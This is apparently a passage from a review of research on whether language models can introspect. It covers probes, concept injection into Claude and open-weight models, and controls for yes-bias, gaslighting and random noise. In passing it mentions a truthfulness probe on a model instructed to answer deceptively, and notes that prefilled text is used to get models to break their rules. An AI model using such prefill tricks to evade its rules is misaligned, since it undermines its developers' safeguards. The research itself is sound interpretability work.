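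The random networks have learned nothing about sentences, numbers or alterations, but attention still carries a large change early in the text to the state at the end. How that state changes depends partly on where the experimenters made the change, and the probe learns this dependence from 360 labelled trials. The probe's weights link a certain pattern to "sentence 4", but nothing in the network has learned to turn that pattern into the digit 4. The result therefore shows that the information reaches the final state, not that the network can report it. To report the change, a model's own later layers have to turn the pattern into an answer when asked.

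The step from carrying such a trace to reporting it may be small. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embedding layers, which convert tokens into vectors and back, and left the rest of each transformer at its random initial values. The networks could then do modular arithmetic, decimal addition and associative recall. If localisation is similar, much of what a model learns during pretraining may be how to read out a signal the architecture already delivers.

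*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) notes that probes do surprisingly well on language models with random weights. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe for drug-likeness scored 0.581 on an untrained network and 0.586 after training, although only the trained network could generate useful molecules. By contrast, the probe's score on OLMo rose from 37.2 to 98.3 per cent within the first 1,000 training steps.

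Rubin and colleagues also ran the no-question test on the pretrained model. In the control, which had no injection, the probe scored 14.3 per cent immediately after the list. This is somewhat above chance, and they could not find out why, so they draw no conclusion from this test about how training changes the spread of the trace. Probes they trained on numbered lists from the random networks also fell to chance on the same text without numbers. Removing the numbers shortened the text too, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but the probes had evidently learned something tied to the layout of the list.

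### Decodable information and used information

Even a very accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information it detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions information left over from earlier processing that later computation never accesses.

A direct way to test whether a model uses information is to remove it and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an earlier language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet deleting this information left BERT's word predictions as accurate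 as before, at about 94 per cent. Deleting broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered their accuracy to 62 per cent. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90 per cent, so most of the drop came from losing the parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues tested the model's final representations, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

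Networks can also carry information that was useless for the task they learned. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent for a probe on a network trained on all tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

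Even when a model uses a property, it may rely on different signals from those the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split the model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked them by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with about 6 per cent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for random features.

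On the nine sentences, the probe's 99.1 per cent and the released base model's 89.6 per cent are close, but here too the probe and the model could depend on different features of the final state. Rubin and colleagues say that their comparison does not show that the model uses what the probe recovers. To show that, someone would have to remove the information the probe relies on and check whether the model's answers get worse.

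A low probe score is not conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a transformer that counts objects in images. In its middle layers, a probe could not reliably read the total count from the state at a single object, but copying that state from an image with two objects into the run for an image with one made the model answer "two". In the final layers, probes read the count from the object states with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those states no longer affected the answer.

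### When probes succeed and reports fail

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model processed a question from a standard benchmark, Ferrara altered part of its computation, usually the residual stream at layer 16, and then asked the model whether anything had changed. Matching sham trials left the computation unchanged. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random altered trial gets a stronger report of change than a random sham trial, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the reports distinguish altered trials from sham trials no better than chance.

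Across 11,216 pairs of trials on two of the models, the AUROC was 0.5007. An equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. In the broader comparison, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change on essentially every readable trial. Mistral-7B reported a change on 94.9 per cent of altered trials, but also on 89.5 per cent of sham trials.

Linear probes did far better on the same two models. At layer 16, they correctly classified 46 of 48 new cases for Qwen and 36 of 48 for Mistral. At layers 20 and 24, they made no errors for either model. Ferrara concludes that the information is available in the internal state but is lost before the verbal report. To check that the test could detect a correct report, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such changes. The fine-tuned copy correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials, using directions not seen in training.

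The probes do not show exactly where the information is lost. They used activations averaged over all prompt positions, which can include the altered positions themselves. A perfect score therefore does not prove that the information had reached the final position, where the model forms its answer. In Rubin and colleagues' main experiment, the probe uses only that position, so its result is better evidence that a trace was available for the report.

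Ferrara's negative result also depends on what the models had to report. Ferrara mainly asked whether anything had changed, and the models could give the same answer every time. When Ferrara asked where a change had occurred, the models had to name a layer, and in 967 of 1,184 altered trials they said they could not. Naming a layer is a much stranger task than choosing one of nine sentences. The result does hold across several kinds of intervention. On three of the models, Ferrara also altered attention heads and other internal features at layers from 8 to 31, and the reports remained close to chance.

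Some models often failed to give an answer that the software could score. In one set of tests, this happened more often after an intervention (14.4 per cent) than in sham trials (11.1 per cent). The estimate is slightly above chance if these trials are dropped and slightly below it if they are counted as no report of change, so Ferrara does not interpret its sign. Ferrara also says the results do not settle what larger models can do and bear only indirectly on ordinary computation.

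The intervention may have affected one model's stated confidence without changing its yes-or-no answer. Qwen2.5-7B said that nothing had changed on all 94 altered and 96 sham trials that gave a readable report. Ferrara also asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Its average confidence was 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered ones, and confidence alone separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647. This AUROC was the largest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting the largest.

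## What models say when a concept is added to their activations

Ferrara's null result contrasts with an earlier, better-known positive result from Lindsey's concept-injection tests on Claude models. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. The study first appeared in October 2025, and much of the later work repeats or modifies its experiments.

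### Making and adding a concept vector

To make a vector for bread, Lindsey gives the model the message "Tell me about bread." and records the residual stream in one layer, at the last token before the reply. That state also contains a good deal unrelated to bread, such as the fact that a user has just asked for information. Lindsey therefore subtracts the average of the states that the same message produces with 100 other words:

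$$v_c = h_c - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b=1}^{100} h_b$$

Here $h_c$ is the state for the concept and each $h_b$ is the state for one of the other words. For a concept that no single word captures, such as text in capital letters, Lindsey compares a prompt in capitals with an ordinary one. The resulting vector may also encode meanings other than the intended one.

Lindsey then adds $\alpha v_c$ to the model's states in the same layer. Of the strengths tried ($\alpha$ = 1, 2, 4 and 8), 2 and 4 worked best. These strengths are not comparable with those of Rubin and colleagues, because Lindsey's multiply the length of the concept vector, whereas Rubin's multiply the typical length of a state. The two scales can differ greatly. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) report in *Did I See It or Think It?* that concept vectors in Google's Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and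 41. They scale each injection to the length of the state it alters, and their best setting adds a vector only a fifth as long as that state.

### Reporting an injected thought

In Lindsey's main experiment, the prompt explains that the researcher will inject a thought about a specific word on half of the trials. After the model's "Ok.", the researcher asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so ..." The concept vector is added to the model's activations from the line break before this question until the end of the reply. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

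When researchers added the vector for capital letters to Opus 4.1's activations, the model began its reply by saying that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, which it linked to loudness or shouting. The conversation before this reply is identical to one without an injection, so the model could not have inferred the injection from the text. An answer that comes before any affected text therefore meets the internality criterion.

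When Lindsey injected the concept "amphitheaters" into a late layer of Opus 4.1, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters", broke off and reported an injected thought. Lindsey does not count such replies as successes, because the model could have inferred the injection from the word it had already written.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, claimed to detect a concept and named the right one, with the claim coming before the name or together with it. The last condition is somewhat loose, since the grading instructions allow "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept, which is fairly similar to the earlier "love" example.

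Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so a rate of 20 per cent means about ten successes, and with sampling error alone the true rate could be from about 11 to 33 per cent. Picking the best of many layers and strengths also tends to inflate the figure. But Opus 4.1 still reported injections in 18 per cent of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This prompt allowed a model inclined to mention bread to do so without claiming a detection.

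Lindsey also injected the concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", and found no increase in "yes". (Whether that settles the matter is a question for the next section.)

Failures were much more common than successes. With "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When "vegetables" was injected too strongly, the model said that fruits and vegetables were good for it. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". With random directions, it succeeded only when the injected vector was as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

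The explanation in the prompt helps a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Among the other Claude models, success did not closely follow general capability. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests claimed injections on many control trials. The base models did too, and none scored above zero once Lindsey subtracted false positives. They may only be bad at deciding when to say yes. Base models may still be able to use such a trace, since the OLMo base model could often pick out the altered sentence in the test by Rubin and colleagues.

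Lindsey finds it unsurprising that a model names the concept once it has detected something, because this kind of steering tends to make models talk about the concept anyway. The detection is harder to explain. Lindsey's simplest suggestion is an anomaly detector, in which individual MLP neurons respond when activity along a particular direction is far from its normal level. A single layer could do this if the normal level were fixed, but it depends on the prompt, so the real mechanism has to be more complex. The mechanism must also have developed for some other purpose, because nobody injected concepts into these models during training.

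### Which tests require reading earlier positions

The injected vector is present at the position where the model chooses the first word of its reply, so higher layers there could react to it without retrieving anything from earlier in the text. Lindsey's main experiment therefore shows that the reply has an internal cause, but not that the model read an earlier state. Two of the other three experiments do require reading one.

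| Experiment | Where Lindsey adds the vector | Does the answer need earlier internal states? | Best layer in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an injected thought | Question and reply | No | About two thirds of the way up |
| Separating a thought from the text | An earlier sentence | Yes | About two thirds of the way up |
| Disowning a prefilled word | A sentence before the word | Yes | Just over halfway up |
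| Holding a word in mind | Nowhere | No, only the written instruction | Effect appears in the upper half |

To test whether models confuse an injected concept with the text they read, Lindsey added the concept only to the tokens of an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." In one version the model had to say what word it thought about while reading the sentence, and in the other it had to repeat the sentence exactly. At intermediate injection strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both. A grader matched the reported word to a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and every Claude model scored well above that.

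The concept can reach the reply only through attention to the altered sentence, but the model doesn't have to detect that anything is wrong. An attention head that copies a prominent concept from the sentence would be enough. Lindsey proposes something close to this, in which the model uses heads in early layers to repeat the line and heads in later layers to answer the question about a thought. Alternatively, both sets of heads may read different directions in the same layers. The ability is also sensitive to wording, and leaving "Answer immediately" out of the prompt made the Opus models much worse.

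In the *prefill* experiment, Lindsey uses the same kind of sentence and question but writes the model's answer for it, an arbitrary word such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models normally call it an accident. When Lindsey adds the vector for "bread" to the activations on the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often says it meant the word and makes up a reason why bread came to mind. Vectors for other words serve as a control. Adding the "bread" vector only after the prefilled word, while the model reads the user's question, does not make the model less likely to call the word an accident. The effect therefore depends on when the vector is added as well as which word it represents.

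Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the word against an earlier intention. The concept vectors fit that interpretation because they come from moments when the model was about to talk about the concept. But an injected vector could also make the sentence itself seem related to bread, which would make "bread" a sensible answer even if the model had never planned to give it. In both explanations the model uses an altered earlier state, but only the first treats that state as an intention. Lindsey allows for possibilities between recomputing an answer from the raw text and reading a finished intention.

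Injecting a vector at the layer that works best for reporting an injected thought had no effect in the prefill experiment, and Lindsey concludes that the two abilities use different mechanisms. The depth limit described earlier may help explain the difference. A vector added two thirds of the way up the network can influence later positions only in the top third. If the model compares words with intentions in its middle layers, the vector enters too late to affect that comparison.

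Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads", a type of attention head that other Anthropic researchers had described, might make the comparison. The query would represent the word that appeared, and the key would represent the word the model had been preparing to say. A strong match would mark the word as intended. Such a circuit would be useful in ordinary operation because people often use prefilled text to get models to break their rules.

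In the last experiment, which used neither injection nor self-report, Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely their activations on the sentence matched the aquarium vector. The match was closer when models were told to think about aquariums, but even when they were told not to, it was usually above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the match disappeared by the final layer, whereas in the Claude 3 models some of it remained.

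Attention to the word "aquariums" in the instruction could produce much of this. Lindsey suggests that the instruction marks the coming sentence as worth the attention of certain heads, which then carry the word along. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a follow-up by Anthropic researchers, makes simple copying less plausible. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about a painting. At a word unrelated to arithmetic, a refined version of the logit lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in higher ones. Neither number appeared in the prompt, so the model had to compute both.

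The same researchers injected concepts into Sonnet 4.5 only during the user's turn, then began its reply for it with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. The model named the right concept in most trials, which required drawing on earlier positions. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". Injecting "lightning" did not make the model say "lightning" earlier in the reply, so the effect was more than a general increase in the chance of saying the word. Because the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, the experiment tested whether the model could identify an injected concept, not whether it could detect one.

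*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports a similar test on Mamba-3 and Nemotron, which use recurrent layers. When the sentence "Yes, I detect an injected thought" was supplied, Mamba-3 ranked the injected word first for 49 of 101 words and Nemotron for 93 of 99. As the paper notes, these results do not show that either model would detect an injection unprompted.

### Noticing without naming in open-weight models

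Outside researchers can't inject vectors into Claude, so they have used models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. In trials with coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9 per cent of the time and Llama up to 31.7 per cent, depending on the layer. Neither model reported one in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). They named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9 per cent of trials for Qwen and 12.9 per cent for Llama.

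"Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 74.8 per cent of the wrong concepts Qwen named and 21.3 per cent of Llama's. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's wrong answers were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this with a well-known theory of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation.

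Wrong guesses alone are weak evidence that noticing an injected concept is separate from naming it, because they come only from trials where the concept's content didn't reach the model's answer. Lederman and Mahowald's attempts to separate the two are more convincing. In one, they replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the concept itself, for example "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4, with no false positives. They also found that Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35, as if continued steering had to overcome the default guess.

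Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection at the end of the user's turn. Qwen then detected injections almost as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. This version closes the gap in Lindsey's design, because the vector is no longer added at the positions that produce the reply, which have to get their information from earlier positions. These results don't show that detection is wholly independent of content, and Lindsey's finding that abstract nouns are easier suggests that it isn't. At many layers, Qwen also said yes just as often when the question was about another model, so Lederman and Mahowald rely on the layers where it did not.

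An independent researcher failed to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B. The researcher injected two concepts, love and capital letters, about two thirds of the way through the network, at layer 84 of 126. A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently said it detected a concept and named it, and made the claim before writing anything that could give the concept away. None of 400 injection trials met this standard, and none of 80 control trials produced a false positive. Weaker injections left the text coherent but the concept did not appear, while stronger ones produced nonsense that contained the concept, such as long runs of the word "caps". Injecting at layers 70, 90 and 100 did no better.

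The null result is good evidence that Lindsey's choice of depth doesn't carry over to Llama, but much weaker evidence that Llama cannot detect injections at all. The researcher suspects that Anthropic's post-training gives Claude an ability that Llama lacks. But Lederman and Mahowald got their best result on the same Llama model at layer 30, less than a quarter of the way through its layers. Their detection rate was only 4.3 per cent at layer 70, and at layer 80 the model named the right concept in 0.7 per cent of coherent replies. The researcher's search began at layer 70, so it would have missed most of what they found. It also used only two concepts and a compressed copy of the model.

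### How the scoring criterion changes the verdict

Results for Llama differ partly because garbled replies are counted differently. Lederman and Mahowald exclude them from their rates, while the strict test counts them as failures. If half of a model's replies were garbled, a detection rate of 30 per cent by the first method would be 15 per cent by the second. Requiring the model to name the concept can change the rate even more. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues scored both detection and naming in six models that process images as well as text. The table shows three of these models beside the two large ones, for which it gives the highest rate across layers.

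| Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False positives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3 of 972 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 3.3% | 0 of 151 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 28.0% | 6.0% | 0 of 51 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |

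By detection alone, Qwen3-VL-8B is the best model in the table. If it must also name the concept, it is the worst.

Even correct naming needs a baseline, because a steered model may name the injected concept whatever it is asked. To measure this, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues kept the injection but asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma-3-27B gave the concept in 3.3 per cent of these trials, compared with 31.3 per cent when they asked about a thought. Qwen3-VL-8B gave it in 8.7 per cent, more often than in the introspection test. Of the five models that followed the instruction, only Gemma did better when the question was about its thoughts. Its result also held for concepts that had not been used to choose the layer and strength of the injection.

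Gemma's success depended heavily on the test conditions, though. Those trials used a plain grey image, and the vector was present only while the model wrote its reply, so it did not have to read any earlier position. Gemma reported an injection in 44.7 per cent of these trials, but in only 15.3 per cent when the image showed an unrelated object. The share in which it also named the concept, without claiming to see it, fell from 34.7 to 2.7 per cent by a slightly looser match. When the injection strength was doubled, Gemma listed the concept as a visible object in about half of the trials. When the researchers altered the image tokens instead, it could describe pizzas in a photograph of a zebra while reporting few or no injections. Unlike Lindsey's models, which distinguished an injected thought from a written sentence, Gemma often failed to distinguish one from a picture.

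A low false positive rate may also be specific to one prompt. With a reworded prompt and no injection, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 per cent of the pictures of objects. It usually named something associated with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple.

Results for smaller models also depend on the task and how it is scored. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six Llama and Gemma models and found that all those with more than one billion parameters scored above chance, with scores generally rising with size. It reports both the best and the average accuracy across all layers and injection strengths. Ferrara's null result came from models of a similar size.

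Most of these experiments inject ordinary words, but *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a test with pain states. The injected state changed a model's behaviour, and a probe could still read it where the answer formed. The model could also be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, even when it was asked while the state was present. The one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points.

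## What the reports respond to: the altered state, any oddity, or a bias toward yes

If a model reports injected thoughts more often with a concept vector than without it, the vector caused the increase, but the model may not have detected anything in particular. The vector might make the model answer yes to almost any question, or put it into an unusual state that a strange prompt could also produce. Lindsey tested the first possibility by asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found that injecting vectors did not increase "yes" answers.

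### A push toward "yes"

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a similar control on Llama 3.1 8B, but measured the model's preference for "YES" over "NO" instead of counting its answers. They injected a vector into one sentence and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. They then injected the same vectors and asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. For each question they calculated how far the injection moved the preference:

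$$\Delta = (\ell_{\text{YES}} - \ell_{\text{NO}})_{\text{injected}} - (\ell_{\text{YES}} - \ell_{\text{NO}})_{\text{not injected}}$$

where $\ell$ is a logit. With the strongest vector at layer 0, the preference rose by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the factual ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was only 0.01. In this test, the injection affected the question about the model's own state no more than the question about breathing underwater.

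If any shift toward "YES" counts as a detection, the model scored 97.3 per cent at that setting, which would have looked impressive without the control. But the model still leaned toward "NO" on average after the shift, because its preference started at −3.96 and rose to about −0.77.

The post *Introspection or entropy?* explains why counting answers, as Lindsey did, can miss such a push. The same change in logits has a large effect on an undecided model's answers and almost none on a confident model's. If $d$ is the preference for "yes" over "no" and these are the only options, the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose an injection adds 3 to $d$. The probability of "yes" rises from 12 to 73 per cent if $d$ starts at −2, but only from 0.005 to 0.09 per cent if it starts at −10, a change too small to notice by counting answers.

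Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw this pattern in their controls. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points for questions with obvious answers. For confusing questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed the probability by up to 25.8 points. The largest change for the question about injected concepts was 39.1 points, but with several of their prompts, the probability changed more for the confusing questions than for this one.

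*Introspection or entropy?* also reports a version of the logit test on 14 open-weight models. On average, the injection shifted answers to the detection question no further toward "yes" than answers to the factual questions. But the models differed widely. The shift was 4.14 larger for the detection question in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 2.83 smaller in one with 32 billion. Because such differences cancel out, the average doesn't rule out that some models detect injections.

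The post proposes that injection makes a model less sure of whatever it was going to answer, so a firm "no" moves toward "yes" and vice versa. To test this, the author reversed the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" and "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A bias toward "yes" would strengthen the correct answer about the Earth, but in several models the injection weakened it. Across all the questions, the model's starting preference largely predicted the direction and size of the shift. Individual models fit this pattern less closely. For example, injection made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model more likely to say that the trial was a control.

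Growing uncertainty can bring a model that leans toward "no" close to even odds, but it can't explain a strong preference for "yes". Fornasiere and colleagues found such a preference when they disturbed a single sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied. Without a disturbance, no model said "yes" in more than 12.6 per cent of trials. At the highest strengths, most models said "yes" in at least 66 per cent of trials with dropout and 95.9 per cent with Gaussian noise. When they asked other questions whose answer was no, such as whether the sentence was in French, no model said "yes" in more than 17.1 per cent of trials. They also asked questions the model had no way to answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads, and concluded that a general push toward "yes" did not explain their results. Llama 3.1 8B was among the models that were worse at detection, which fits Hahami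 and colleagues' findings.

*Introspection or entropy?* also tested whether models could identify the injected concept. It asked them whether they detected a thought about, for example, oceans, while injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". No model said "yes" significantly more often when the concepts matched. The paper concludes that the reports fail the internality and metacognitive criteria. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that notices an injection without recognising the concept, as the large open-weight models often did, would give the same result, and its report would still have an internal cause. The test also averages over seven depths and five strengths, many of which may not work for a given model.

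Localisation is a better test because a bias toward "yes" does not help a model choose among sentences. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". The model chose the right number in up to 88 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They injected the vector into each sentence in turn, so a preference for certain numbers could not produce this result either. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the one with the stronger injection with up to 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

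So the model that failed the yes-or-no test did have usable information about the injection. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after roughly the first third of the layers. Some of that decline may come from Hahami and colleagues adding vectors of the same length at every layer, since a model's states usually get longer with depth and the later injections would then be relatively weaker. But Zou and colleagues, who scaled each vector to the state it altered, also got their best localisation with injections at layer 0 or 3.

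### Altered activations or an unusual state

Localisation shows that a model can respond to something specific about one part of the text. It doesn't show that the model can tell an alteration of its activations from other kinds of oddity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out that Lindsey's main experiment can't show this either. On every injected trial, someone has altered the model's activations and the model is in an unusual state. On every control trial, neither is true. A correct answer could therefore depend on either fact. (They also criticise experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations, because a classifier that sees only the input does as well.)

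To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, which pushes the model toward a concept without altering its activations. The prompt begins with statements such as "You are obsessed with" the concept and "Everything you say must be related to" it. If the model detects only altered activations, it should treat these trials as controls, or as prompt manipulation when it has that option.

When the only possible answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reported a fair share of the real injections and gave few false alarms on control trials, but they also reported injections on gaslight trials. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in none of the control trials, 10.9 per cent of the injected trials and 48.5 per cent of the gaslight trials. This version of the test is a little unfair, since "injection" was the only answer available for reporting any kind of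 interference.

Singh and colleagues therefore added prompt manipulation as a third answer. Llama-3.1-70B scored near chance and tended to choose injection. Qwen-3-32B mostly said that nothing had happened, and Gemma-3-27B did no better than guessing on either kind of manipulated trial. With a reworded prompt, Llama's answers were more informative:

| What the experimenters did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
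|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported some kind of manipulation on 78 per cent of injected trials, 45 per cent of gaslight trials and 34 per cent of control trials. When the experimenters injected a concept, it often detected a manipulation, but it attributed this to the prompt about as often as to the injection.

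The bottom row is strange because the model said in 55 per cent of these trials that nothing had happened, although it could have identified them by reading the prompt. Perhaps it did not understand how the three answers applied to its situation. In that case, its failure to separate the two manipulations is weaker evidence about its access to its own activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two answers is not enough to show introspective ability. They don't claim that the models lack this ability, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two manipulations apart.

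An experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also suggests that models don't recognise what kind of intervention was made. The researchers injected a concept but told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights toward that concept, then asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. When the prompt included the document that explains how a transformer could introspect, the model was right 84 per cent of the time, averaged over injected and control trials, compared with 70 per cent when the prompt correctly described the injection.

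The later layers also carry information about which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injected vector and asked the model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. The logit lens at layer 62 of 64 showed the right choice clearly for "programming" (99.9 per cent) and "death" (89 per cent), but the model never picked "cats" or "bread". Over all nine concepts, the model's choices conveyed up to 1.66 bits of information about which one had been injected, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$, whereas a generic sign of oddity could not identify the concept. But the model identified concepts best under a prompt where it detected injections no better than chance, so information about a concept can persist without the model recognising that it was injected.

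### Why random noise is noticed in some experiments and not in others

Two of the studies found that models do not report random noise, which they would do if they reported any large disturbance. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, noise of the same length as the concept vector hardly changed the probability of "yes". Zou and colleagues injected random directions at one of ten tokens and asked which token they had altered, with "none" as another option. Their Qwen, Llama and Gemma models chose the right token in 0.8, 6.7 and 0 per cent of trials, compared with 48, 72 and 84 per cent for concept vectors. With random directions, the models named a token instead of answering "none" about as often as they did without any injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the mechanism's response depends on what was injected, not merely on whether anything was.

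Fornasiere and colleagues found the opposite, as all eight of their models could locate Gaussian noise. One of the eight was Llama 3.1 8B, which Zou and colleagues also tested, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The experiments themselves were very different:

| | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Fornasiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do you detect an injected thought? | Which of ten tokens, or none? | Which of two sentences? |
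| Part of the text | First exchange of the conversation | One token | One whole sentence |
| Layers | 21 to 42 of 64 | Layer 0 or 3 | All layers |
| Strength of the noise | Same length as the concept vector | 3 to 6 times the length of the state | A range chosen by its effect on the model |
| Result | Almost no change in "yes" | Below chance | About 80% or more |

The form of the question matters, because a model that must choose between two sentences can use even a faint trace, which it could ignore if "none" were an option. But this does not explain everything, since most of Fornasiere's models also reported noise when asked a yes-or-no question about a single sentence. The amount of text does not seem decisive either, as most models still located the disturbance with 90 per cent accuracy in three-token sentences. Disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than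 disturbing all of them, so the early injections in Zou's experiment should not have been a disadvantage.

Strength is a more likely explanation. Ferrara notes that adding two vectors of the same length makes changes of equal size but can do different amounts of damage. A random direction has only a small component along any direction that later layers read, whereas a concept vector probably lies mostly along directions the model uses. Fornasiere and colleagues chose noise strengths ranging from where models began to locate the noise to where they started to fail simple comprehension questions, and added fresh noise at many layers. Zou and colleagues added one random vector at one layer, at a strength they had chosen because it worked best for concepts.

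Zou's comparison also favours concepts because it sets the best concepts against typical random directions. From a large vocabulary, the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately, but they did not select the random directions. Rubin and colleagues did not select concepts this way in their nine-sentence test, and random directions scored not much lower than concepts there.

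The results don't really conflict, because models can fail to report random noise at a vector length where they report the best concept vectors, and still report noise that is more disruptive. This weakens the claim that the reports are selective for concepts. To settle the matter, someone could repeat Zou's task with noise that disrupts the model as much as the concepts do.

Fornasiere and colleagues also checked whether models were choosing the sentence whose words seemed less likely. For most models, disturbing the second copy of a sentence made its words more likely, perhaps because the prompt had led the model to expect a disturbed copy. These models were therefore responding to something other than improbable text. The researchers suggest that the models may track how far a state lies from its usual range, but did not test this.

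### Causal bypass

Even a report that changes with every intervention may not depend on the state it describes. This is causal bypass, the problem that Morris and Plunkett raised in their post of November 2025. If a report $R$ is grounded, an intervention $I$ affects it by way of the state $S$:

$$I \rightarrow S \rightarrow R.$$

In a bypass, $I$ affects $S$ and $R$ separately.

Bypass is hardest to rule out when the intervention is fine-tuning, as with the model trained to take risks. As Morris and Plunkett note, other researchers had already acknowledged that a behaviour and a model's description of it might be "two different effects of the same training data". To show that the report depends on the state, an experimenter would have to change the state without teaching the model how to describe it. Later work has tried to reduce bypass by changing how models are trained.

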